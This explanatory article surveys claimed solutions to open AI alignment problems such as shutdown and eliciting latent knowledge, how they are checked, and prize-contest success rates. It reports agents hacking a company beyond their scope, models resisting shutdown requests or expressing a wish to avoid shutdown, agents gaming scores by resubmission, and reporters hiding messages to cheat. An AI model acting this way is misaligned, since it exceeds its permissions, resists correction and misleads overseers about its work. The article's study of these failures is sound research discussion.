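# Individual researchers' claims to have solved open AI alignment problems: how often they succeed and how they are judged

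## What counts as claiming to solve an open alignment problem?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the modern problem back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In a recent alignment failure that Großmann describes, agents run by OpenAI hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but carried on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same.

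Several alignment problems are open, meaning the field does not regard them as solved. Since the early 2000s, individuals have announced solutions to them in papers, contest entries and forum posts. To measure how often these people succeed, we need to know which problem each one claims to have solved and what would count as success.

### The problems

The shutdown problem is how to design a capable agent that shuts down when told to, without trying to prevent or cause the instruction. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on, since it can't pursue the goal once it is off, but too large a reward for shutting down can give it a reason to provoke its own shutdown. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) studied the problem as a small-scale version of corrigibility, the broader property of accepting correction and shutdown by one's operators.

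Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report the information it represents internally rather than what a human would believe. Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and someone tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. The model may represent the tampering internally. But a model that reports what a human viewer would conclude can score just as well in training as one that reports what it represents.

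Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. A cleaning robot trained only in houses where dirt lay under windows might learn to head for windows. In a new house, it would move around just as skilfully but clean the wrong places. The open problem is how to prevent this, or at least detect it.

Specifying human values means stating what people want precisely enough for a machine to act on it. Großmann separates three difficulties: deciding which values to aim for when people disagree, finding out what people want, and coping with changes in what they value, which AI systems partly cause.

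These problems differ considerably in how precisely they have been stated, which matters for judging claims to have solved them. Soares and colleagues gave five conditions for the shutdown problem: the agent must shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. For ELK, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published a running list of counterexamples, which are cases allowed by the problem's assumptions in which a proposal fails. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* called the problem unsolved in the worst case, because for every training strategy ARC's members had thought of, they could describe a model that would answer badly despite knowing better. The other two problems have no criteria this definite. The organisers of AI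 Alignment Awards, a pair of essay contests on goal misgeneralization and shutdown, admitted that many core problems, including both of theirs, were not yet defined well enough for precise grading.

A claim to have solved the shutdown problem should specify which version, because the conditions for a solution vary between papers. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the five conditions from 2015 to three: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent about to do something catastrophic perhaps ought to encourage its operators to stop it. An agent designed to encourage this would fail the 2015 test but could pass Thorstad's.

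Mostly obedient behaviour in current systems does not show that the shutdown problem is solved either. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded tasks and tested seven current models 63,000 times. The models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of task, and no model complied in every scenario. These rates are low, but the shutdown problem concerns agents that can disable the button, and testing replies to a typed request provides only a little evidence about such agents.

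### Four strengths of claim

The strongest claim is to a full solution, meaning a proposal that meets all the stated conditions. It is up to the people who posed the problem, not the claimant, to decide whether it does. The forum post *AI alignment solution highly performing reward free agents* claims a full solution in its title. In the text, however, the author concedes that the method could go wrong, calls it only "significantly safer than the existing ones", and makes the full strategy depend on two capabilities that nobody had yet publicly achieved. Such claims are hard to count because the classification depends on whether one goes by the title or the text.

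For alignment as a whole, "solved" also has no agreed meaning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people avoid losing control of superintelligent AI and gain access to its main benefits, and do so by building superintelligent agents whose main abilities they can safely use. He would call never building such agents "avoiding" the problem. He also lists stricter standards that his definition does not require, such as safety that holds however powerful the systems become, and safety measures that let developers keep pace with reckless competitors.

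Some researchers make the more modest claim of having solved a subproblem. Alignment problems often contain smaller ones. For example, *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a "switch problem", in which an AI must change from one goal to another at the press of a button without caring whether anyone presses it. This is part of the shutdown problem, which is itself part of corrigibility. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) writes of a small set of values for corrigibility, "We therefore answer this open question". The proposal replaces an agent's single reward with five, in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Nayebi proves that such an agent meets four of the five 2015 conditions in a one-step game, where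 the condition about successors does not arise, and then extends the guarantee to many steps with a bounded chance of failure. Nayebi says the five rewards must still be learned accurately from data. That is a large task, and a reader could reasonably call the result either a partial result (a theorem or method that advances a problem without solving it) or a solution to the problem as formalized.

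Claimants do not always accept each other's solutions. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by Koen Holtman, offers proofs that an agent design meets the shutdown conditions. For the two conditions about pressing and disabling the button, however, the argument yields only "a high likelihood" and rests on an assumption about the agent's reward. Holtman called the technical side of corrigibility mostly solved in a comment on AI Alignment Awards, but Nayebi later found that existing proposals satisfied the criteria only partially.

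Other people claim to have a research programme, a continuing line of work that they expect to lead to a solution. Thornley's paper is an example. Its three theorems show why shutdown is hard, and Thornley expects the eventual solution to consist of conditions on an agent's preferences, a proof that those conditions make it shut down properly, and a way of training agents to satisfy them. No single counterexample refutes an expectation like that, because the work can only lead to a solution or stall, and either may take years.

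Some researchers claim to have proved that no solution exists. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that alignment rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five proofs, one of them about how hard it is to check that a system is safe. Großmann also thinks alignment is unsolvable in general, but cites Yao for the much narrower claim that, in certain settings, checking whether a sufficiently flexible system meets a stringent safety requirement is coNP-complete, meaning no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

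Most impossibility proofs about alignment concern the worst case, or an arbitrary system handed over for inspection. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. They conclude that no general procedure can check whether an arbitrary model is aligned, and recommend designing models so that alignment is guaranteed from the start. The recommendation is consistent with the proof because a developer can choose to write a program that can be checked. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, surveyed theorems of this sort and found some too specific, or too dependent on unstated assumptions, to apply widely. A valid impossibility theorem may therefore not settle whether alignment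 can be achieved in practice.

### Individual and independent

An individual researcher is someone who presents a proposal under their own name rather than as an organisation's work. An independent researcher also holds no salaried post at a laboratory, university or research institute when they present it. Nayebi wrote the 2025 paper alone but works at Carnegie Mellon University, and so is an individual researcher but not an independent one.

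The line is blurry because alignment researchers move between grants, universities and laboratories, often within a few years. Thornley wrote the 2024 paper at Oxford and was at the National University of Singapore by October 2026. Biyani, the first author of the *ShutdownMod* paper, lists only MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, and it is debatable whether a place on such a programme counts as a post. Going by a person's position when they made the claim is sensible, but it does not settle every case. Someone may work out an idea on a grant and publish it two years later while at a university, and the paper will list the university.

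### What can happen to a claim

The outcomes form a rough ladder:

1. No response: nobody answers in public.
2. Answered with an objection: someone names a flaw, a missing condition or an unacceptable cost.
3. Prize or grant: a funder or contest pays for the work.
4. Built on by others: other researchers extend the proposal, test it or use it in their own work.
5. Used in practice: developers apply it to real systems.
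6. Accepted as a full solution: the people who posed the problem agree that the proposal meets all its conditions.

A claim is classified by the highest level it has reached, though it may have reached several lower ones too. ARC gave David Dalrymple $5,000 for an ELK proposal, and in the same announcement it added counterexamples to the existing proposals it was rewarding. Thorstad makes a different kind of objection to the shutdown literature, arguing that the proposed solutions reduce performance too much. An author could accept that and still maintain that the solutions work. Prizes, follow-up work and practical use are all forms of uptake, and a proposal can have plenty of uptake without being correct.

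### Base rates

A base rate is the share of claims of a given kind that turn out a given way, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Both involve choices that can matter more than the data.

In an invented example, 1,000 forum posts in one year announce a solution to some alignment problem. Of these, 100 are serious entries, meaning they state the problem's conditions and explain how the proposal meets them. Twenty of the serious entries are later published as papers. Ten serious entries win a prize or grant or achieve something better, and eight of those ten are among the published papers. Other researchers build on four of the serious entries, all published.

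| Invented reference class | Prize, grant or better | Built on by others or better |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 posts | 10 (1%) | 4 (0.4%) |
| 100 serious entries | 10 (10%) | 4 (4%) |
| 20 published proposals | 8 (40%) | 4 (20%) |

Data from the same year can give a success rate of 0.4 per cent or 40 per cent, and both are correct. The higher rate comes from a group that had already been screened, so it doesn't apply to someone who has just published a first forum post.

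Suppose also that none of the 1,000 was accepted as a full solution. Every row would then show zero, but the rows with more claims would be stronger evidence that the true success rate is low. If past claims are a fair sample of their kind, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level the true rate could be as high as about 14 per cent after zero successes in 20 claims, but only about 0.3 per cent after zero in 1,000.

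### Why there is no register

No one has a complete list of claims from which to compute success rates. The nearest attempt is *AI-Plans.com*, a website built to collect "most, if not all" plans for alignment, together with criticisms of each. Its builders were adding about five plans a day and expected to finish collecting them in a week. On a later fundraising page, the team reported over 180 plans, with users still posting more. The collection is useful, but it holds what people chose to submit, and nobody knows what fraction of all claims that is. In the discussion of *Brief summary of AI-Plans.com*, a reader objected that understanding another researcher's work can be really hard, and that a few months' effort was unlikely to change this.

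It is hard to decide which posts belong on a list of claimed solutions. *My Plan to Build Aligned Superintelligence* presents its author's best plan to solve AI alignment. The author had taken up the subject about two months earlier and wrote the first draft in an hour, on a friend's advice, as an exercise in clearing up confusions. Including the post would add one more failed solution to the list, even though the author mostly wanted to learn something. But if it were left out for that reason, someone would have to judge the intentions behind every other post as well.

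The claims that fared worst are the hardest to find. Contest entries went privately to the organisers, and a post that drew no reply leaves little trace. The existing counts come mostly from people who handled each claim as it arrived, such as contest judges and forum moderators.

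## How is a proposed solution checked?

Most claimed solutions concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, so the people who check them often have only an argument to evaluate. They can look for a case in which the proposal fails, or compare it with a theorem about what is possible. They can also run an experiment if current models already show the problem on a small scale. Reviewers, contest judges and forum voters sometimes reach their verdicts with very little of this evidence.

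### Searching for counterexamples

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), the report in which ARC set out the ELK problem, describes the research as a game. A builder proposes a way of training a model, and a breaker describes a situation where that training would go wrong. If the breaker succeeds, the builder has to propose something new.

Their running example is an AI system that operates the defences of a vault with a diamond in it. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out actions whose forecasts look good to people. Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. The builder therefore adds a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal state and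 answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

The builder first proposes training the reporter on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones. The breaker replies that this training cannot separate a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into human terms, from a "human simulator", which reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a person. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

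The builder might then have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and record what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer will give the wrong answer, and training will correct the reporter. The breaker then proposes a reporter that simulates a person thorough enough to check all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the training but still fails when the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

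To win a round, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it has the information to answer correctly. The builder can reply that the breaker's scenario contradicts itself, or that training would produce the honest reporter. But the scenario only has to be possible, not likely, and one is enough to rule out the proposal.

ARC told contest entrants that a breaker would usually try assuming that the model does whatever scores best in training, even if that means gaming the score. Authors can test their own proposals against this assumption before publishing them.

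### A worked case: continuity

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal by Sam Marks that, in the organisers' judgement, handled every counterexample they had listed. It starts from a robber who raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond in place. The screen takes a second to go up in the first attempt, half a second in the next, then a quarter, and so on. By the tenth attempt it takes about two thousandths of a second and goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer notices nothing.

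The world barely changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth. A direct translator reports the theft both times, but a human simulator reports it through the ninth attempt and on the tenth says the diamond is safe, because a person watching would no longer see anything wrong. The proposal was to penalize sudden changes like this one, so that training would favour the direct translator.

Turning the idea into a training rule requires defining a small change in the world. The obvious way is to use the predictor's internal state, the long list of numbers that encodes the situation. For two such states *z* and *z′*, *R(z)* and *R(z′)* are the reporter's answers, with 1 meaning "the diamond is there" and 0 meaning "it is gone". The rule adds a penalty when *z* and *z′* are close but *R(z)* and *R(z′)* are far apart. If the ninth and tenth attempts produce similar states, the rule penalizes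 the human simulator, whose answer jumps from 0 to 1, but not the direct translator, whose answer stays at 0.

ARC replied that similar states need not describe similar worlds. A predictor might store its information as something like a list of sentences, and inserting the word "not" would then barely change the state but greatly change the world it describes. If two states differ only in whether the robber took the diamond, and the camera shows the same reassuring picture in both, the direct translator has to jump between 0 and 1, so it incurs the penalty. The human simulator, which the rule was supposed to eliminate, answers 1 both times because the video is the same, so it avoids the penalty.

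One possible repair is to train the predictor to use smoother states, such as ones that change continuously over time. ARC doubted that such states always exist, and added that even if they do, smooth causes can have abrupt effects. For example, a slight difference in a ball's momentum can determine whether it clears a ledge, and therefore where it is a few seconds later. ARC had not seen or found any definition of continuity that avoided these problems.

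Marks won a prize for a proposal that ARC refuted in the same post, since the rules required only an idea that needed a new counterexample. The refutation is fairly narrow, because ARC showed only that a predictor could store information in an awkward way, not that real predictors do. The continuity rule might still work on some kinds of model.

ARC sorted the other proposals into families by the counterexamples that defeated them. Some proposals rewarded the reporter for being useful to another AI system. Others limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read, compressed the predictor's state, altered that state to test the reporter's answers, or trained a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The families in ARC's post cover about 90 per cent of the submissions, so a few counterexamples can rule out many proposals.

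Surviving a search for counterexamples is weaker evidence than failing one, because it shows only that the people who tried could not think of a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues would treat a proposal that survives as ready for testing in practice. A breaker, the person looking for counterexamples, can also dismiss a sound idea too quickly with a vague story about how it would fail. Christiano and colleagues say it should always be possible to make the story precise, but admit they very rarely do so fully before deciding whether the breaker has won.

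### Impossibility theorems

Christiano and colleagues hoped that if the builder kept losing, the game would at least produce one test case that defeated every strategy they could think of. An impossibility theorem is a stricter version of this, because it proves that no design can meet a certain set of conditions all at once. If a proposal appears to meet all of them, anyone checking it can look for the one it fails to meet.

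A toy version of the shutdown problem has four conditions:

1. The agent picks whichever action has the highest expected reward.
2. It earns 10 if it stays on and finishes its task, and 0 if someone shuts it down.
3. It can disable the shutdown button at no cost.
4. It leaves the button alone.

If there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the button, leaving it alone is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and disabling it is worth 10. An agent that meets the first three conditions will therefore disable the button and violate the fourth condition. The same is true for any nonzero chance of a press.

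A designer who wants the agent to leave the button alone has to drop one of the other conditions. The designer can put the button out of the agent's reach, change how the agent chooses between actions, or give the agent 10 when someone shuts it down, so that it expects 10 whatever it does. The last option is roughly the idea behind utility indifference. If an author claims to have kept all four conditions, either the proof contains a mistake or the author has changed what one of the conditions means without saying so. Thornley's shutdown theorems allow the same kind of check under much more general assumptions.

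The theorem does not establish whether the missing condition matters. A reward of 10 for shutdown removes the agent's reason to disable the button but gives it no reason to keep the button working, and the four conditions do not reveal this drawback. If a theorem rests on an unstated assumption, a proposal that seems to do what the theorem rules out may instead violate that assumption, and its author may be right to do so.

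### Experiments

If a failure already appears in current models, someone can train a model with the proposed method and measure the result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested ideas from 28 human researchers this way in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They mainly wanted to compare AI agents with people at this work, which required putting a batch of individual proposals through the same test.

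The 28 researchers had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures in the study, which included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training objective, the data sources and a way to generate the data. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, used it to train a small open model three times with different random seeds, and scored the results.

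The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes. For each benchmark, a standard test with a numerical result, the formula is:

closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their scores, so it was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. A method also scored zero if it significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

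The human ideas were compared with methods proposed by agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, using the score of each method to propose the next, and tested roughly 150 methods per failure. They beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the check for lost abilities scored above zero.

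In its summary of the experiment, Anthropic compares the 85 per cent of the gap that the agents closed on deception with the 20 per cent that people closed. But the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages the proposals of six researchers. The difference is much smaller when only the best method from each side is compared. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

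Chen and colleagues do not treat even the best-against-best result as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and could not revise it, while the agents could learn from every failed attempt. Picking the highest of about 150 noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. They add that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better. They see the result as support for dividing the work, with people building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents find. A repeat of the comparison by someone outside Anthropic would be useful, since the study came out of the company's own fellowship programme and its model won.

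The team also gave the agents a human idea to start from in thirty runs, which did about as well as thirty runs without one. Both groups of agents had read the same published research, so this doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

A good score can also be misleading. When the agents optimized against a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2.0 per cent on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9 per cent). One deception method with a barely positive score left its model behaving worse in simulated conversations than a model with no extra training. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

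This kind of test only works for a failure that someone already knows how to measure. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, though the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, does not. Chen and colleagues say their study leaves out problems that are hard to supervise, such as ELK. To score a solution to ELK, a grader would need to be able to tell an honest answer from a convincing false one.

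In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry mainly about alignment research that looks compelling but contains critical errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Researchers who miss such an error go ahead believing the system is safe, whereas they would know if they had failed to find any solution. The paper is about research by AI agents, but a persuasive human proposal could mislead people in the same way.

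### Reviewers, judges and voters

People make the final decision in peer review, the ELK contest and the annual review on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment proposals first appear.

| | Who decides | On what criteria | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | A few specialists, with an editor or conference chair | Soundness, novelty, importance and clarity | Usually some months after submission |
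| ELK contest | ARC, which posed the problem | Whether the proposal needs a new counterexample | About a month after the deadline, according to ARC's plan |
| LessWrong annual review | Members of the forum, by vote | Whether the post still seems valuable | Roughly one to two years after posting |

Peer reviewers mostly judge the written paper and seldom rerun its experiments. Acceptance means that a paper is a competent contribution, which it can be without solving the problem in its title. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a second expert checked each of the 30 human ideas for technical soundness, grounding in the cited work, clarity and completeness before it was accepted. All 30 passed, including those that later scored zero. The experts were not trying to predict scores, so the zeros do not show that they judged wrongly, but their approval did not guarantee that a method would work.

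In the ELK contest, ARC offered $5,000 for any proposal that handled all the existing counterexamples. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed sufficiently promising or required a new idea to break. These criteria were unusually definite for alignment, but they could become stricter during the contest. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC might publish a counterexample to it, which later entries also had to handle. The same idea could therefore get a different verdict a few weeks later. ARC afterwards admitted to "many fuzzy judgment calls" and to slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It also warned that failing to win a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

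LessWrong held its first annual review in December 2019, for posts from 2018. Members nominate posts, write assessments of them and vote. The delay gives other people time to build on an idea or find flaws in it, whereas contest judges and peer reviewers have to decide sooner. However, members may vote for a post because it explained a problem well or started a useful argument, so a high ranking does not mean that the proposal works. The review can also miss correct proposals, because members are unlikely to nominate posts that everyone has forgotten.

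### The dispute over worst-case standards

ARC's standard is strict and may rule out methods that would work in practice. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, warns that many of the objections in ARC's report will seem "speculative or nitpicky or bizarre".

One example is the proposal to add more cameras to the vault. Christiano and colleagues agree that having many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on them because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might get past them all. ARC was just as strict about the hope, which it describes as common among machine-learning researchers, that a model trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes smaller adjustments than becoming dishonest. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that develops a second, quite different way of forecasting, for which a human simulator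 is easier to learn than a direct translator. A critic can reply that neither objection gives much reason to expect failure in a real system. ARC itself wrote that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

Christiano and colleagues defend this test partly because they fear that a method that relies on people outwitting the system could stop working soon after systems become more capable than people, with little warning and no time to develop another. The test is also quick, because a breaker can try an idea against a simple imaginary case in an afternoon, without building anything or waiting for results. In *My research methodology*, Christiano adds that considering a very wide range of possible failures helps researchers find methods that have a good chance of working even if they don't know what future AI will look like. He guesses that there is a 25 to 50 per cent chance of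 finding a strategy for which nobody can come up with a plausible story of disastrous failure. That implies a 50 to 75 per cent chance that every proposal will fail the test, although he expects the failures to identify the really hard cases.

The standard allows for degrees. According to the Astral Codex Ten essay, ARC would like at least to maximize the number of pessimistic assumptions needed to make a proposal fail. ARC applied a similar standard in the contest. It gave prizes to some proposals that it could defeat only by making a further pessimistic assumption about the world, and honourable mentions to similar proposals that failed without that assumption.

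Whether a counterexample refutes a proposal also depends on what its author has claimed. ARC's problem includes the worst case, so one valid counterexample refutes a claim to have solved it. The same counterexample does little to weaken the claim that a method makes current models more honest, which people can test by training models and measuring their honesty. People still disagree about how closely future systems will resemble the ones that breakers imagine, and nobody can settle that yet.

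Cost is now a weaker reason to argue about a method instead of testing it, at least for failures that people can measure. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the computing needed to train the models. They paid their human researchers $150 an hour, or $1,200 for an idea that took the full eight hours. At these prices, it may be cheaper to try a method than to argue about it. But no one can yet run a shutdown test on an agent far more capable than today's, so a counterexample on paper is still the cheapest way to find a mistake in claims about such agents.

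## What share of contest entries solved the problem?

Contests are the best source of success rates for claimed solutions because their organisers know how many people tried and failed. Three contests held between 2017 and 2023 drew about 414 entries and awarded 56 main prizes. The organisers did not recognise any entry as a full solution.

| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Award rate | Honourable mentions | Full solutions |
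|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 | 99 | 17 | 17% | none | 0 |
| ELK prize, 2022 | 197 | 32 | 16% | 24 | 0 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 7 | 6% | 5 or 6 | 0 |

The award rates leave out honourable mentions, which were worth $1,000 each. Including them raises the rate to 28 per cent for the ELK prize and to 10 or 11 per cent for AI Alignment Awards. The second rate is uncertain because the organisers reported five honourable mentions but listed six people.

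### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran this prize on LessWrong with money from Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. They asked for new technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment and accepted blog posts as well as papers. The judging was openly subjective, and the rules for the second round gave Christiano the final decision.

| Round | Open | Entries | Prizes | Paid |
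|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November to December 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April to June 2018 | 12 (participants) | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported in *Announcement* that the first round drew far more entries than they had hoped for, and they tripled the planned prize money. They gave first prize to Scott Garrabrant for classifying the ways in which optimizing a stand-in for a goal can fail to achieve the goal itself. In the second round, the top award went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev's next *Announcement* (2018). Only 12 people entered the third round (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). Mowshowitz and Slepnev ended the prize after the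 fourth round, in which one of the two first prizes of $7,500 went to Alexander Turner for a way of penalizing an AI system's side effects, according to their final *Announcement*.

The total of 99 entries is approximate, because the organisers gave the first figure only as "over 40" and the third counts participants, who could each submit several pieces. The award rate was therefore probably a little below 17 per cent. The total prize money is also uncertain, because LessWrong's summary gives it as $50,000 but lists four rounds that add up to $60,000.

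The zero in the last column is less informative for this contest than for the other two, because the organisers set no particular problem. People could enter, and win, without trying to solve one. Garrabrant, for example, classified several ways to fail and didn't claim to prevent them.

### The ELK prize

ARC received 197 proposals in January and February 2022 and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The prizes and honourable mentions totalled $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000.

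A person's chance of winning was higher than 16 per cent, because some people submitted more than one proposal. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) did not allow them to collect a separate prize for each, and they could expect little more than their best proposal would have earned alone. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports 30 distinct proposals from 25 people and $70,000 in prizes for eight of those people, though it names only seven. Roughly 30 per cent of these early entrants won something. They may have had an easier task than later entrants, who had to deal with any counterexamples ARC published in the meantime.

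ARC described at least one counterexample to every family of proposals in its results, so the problem remained unsolved by its own standard. ARC kept working on ELK after the contest. In 2026, Chen and colleagues still listed ELK among the problems too hard to supervise for their experiments.

### AI Alignment Awards

AI Alignment Awards ran two essay contests, one on goal misgeneralization and one on the shutdown problem. It required no experience in AI safety and mainly targeted newcomers. It advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000 unless it received something exceptional. Four people judged the first round, and three established alignment researchers, Nate Soares, Richard Ngo and John Wentworth, judged the second.

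The seven main prizes totaled $61,000. On goal misgeneralization, Thane Ruthenis won $11,000, Pedro Afonso Oitavén de Sousa $6,000 and Paul de Font-Reaulx $5,000. On shutdown, Elliott Thornley won $16,000, Maximilian Snyder $11,000, Elliot Nelson $6,000 and a team of four $6,000. Soares called Thornley's entry "a great start".

Three years later, Max Harms, a researcher who manages a fund for work on corrigibility, wrote that the wider subject was still "very nascent" more than a decade after the first important work. Harms (2026), in *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, added that even the members of his own hand-picked research group seemed broadly confused about the basics.

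### What the judges were rewarding

Judges in all three contests gave money to people whose proposals they did not expect to work. In the first round of the AI Alignment Prize, John Maxwell won $2,000 for a post on making AI friendly. Mowshowitz and colleagues liked its philosophical ideas but wrote, "We aren't fans of John's overall proposal". Ruthenis's entry to AI Alignment Awards won $11,000. Wentworth wrote, "The proposal itself isn't particularly promising, as the author recognizes," but he praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem.

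An ELK prize meant only that a proposal had survived the counterexamples ARC had listed so far. The difference between a prize and an honourable mention was often small. For example, many people suggested rewarding the reporter for giving answers that another AI system finds useful. ARC gave such a proposal an honourable mention if the reporter could cheat simply by hiding messages in its choice of words, and a prize if the proposal blocked that trick and ARC needed a subtler one.

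A prize from AI Alignment Awards meant roughly that the judges considered the entry a useful contribution. De Font-Reaulx argued that an AI system could predict people's preferences better if it learned how some of their values serve other values, but he said his entry did not yet offer a practical solution. Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer, Kamile Lukosiute and Karina Nguyen won a prize in the shutdown contest for using language models to write tests of model behaviour. They found that training on human feedback made models express a greater desire to avoid being shut down, which is valuable evidence about the problem but was not meant as a solution.

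Snyder's entry was a proof that two attractive requirements for an agent conflict. An agent that doesn't care whether it is shut down should presumably satisfy both:

- If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, it prefers the one with the higher expected score.
- If one action scores higher than another when shutdown happens, and also when it doesn't, it prefers that action, whatever the chances of shutdown.

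The second requirement is there to stop the agent from giving up any of its score to make shutdown more or less likely. An invented example with four actions is enough to produce the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

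A scores higher than B whether or not shutdown happens, so the agent must prefer A to B. B and C have the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected score, so the agent must prefer B to C. C scores higher than D in both cases, so the agent must prefer C to D. But D and A have the same chance of shutdown and D has the higher expected score, so the agent must also prefer D to A, which makes its preferences circular.

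Soares expected the result to help people analyse proposals by asking which of the two requirements each one gives up. It was a good partial result by the judges' standards. An award rate of 6 per cent therefore measures how often people produced something the judges found worth paying for, not how often they solved the problem.

### How high could the true success rate be?

Suppose every entry has the same chance *p* of being a full solution, and that one entry's success tells us nothing about another's. The chance that *n* entries contain no solution is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we can look for the value at which a complete failure would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

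(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 1.5 per cent for the 197 ELK proposals. Including the 118 AI Alignment Awards entries brings the total to 315 and lowers the limit to about 0.95 per cent. The AI Alignment Prize is better left out because it was not a contest to solve a stated problem.

These figures are upper limits. The true rate could be far lower, but a rate just below the limit is also consistent with the results. If 1 per cent of ELK proposals were correct on average, a contest with 197 of them would still produce no solution about 14 per cent of the time. At a rate of 5 per cent, this would happen less than once in 20,000 contests.

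The calculation is only a guide, mainly because the entries were not independent. The proposals resembled one another more than ARC had expected, and ARC had already considered most of the approaches they explored. In its list of the main ideas, 16 of the 29 credits are for making the reporter useful to another AI system, and all 16 would fail if that idea did. If the 197 proposals contained only 20 independent ideas, the upper limit would be about 14 per cent instead of 1.5.

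Entrants also borrowed from each other. In a comment on *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, David Dalrymple, who had won an earlier award from ARC, estimated that he would have been only half as likely to think of his idea without a comment by Scott Viteri. He proposed giving Viteri a quarter of the money, reasoning that Viteri's comment was responsible for half the value and that they should split that half evenly. Viteri later won $10,000 for his own proposal. Such exchanges are good for research, but they make it hard to count separate attempts.

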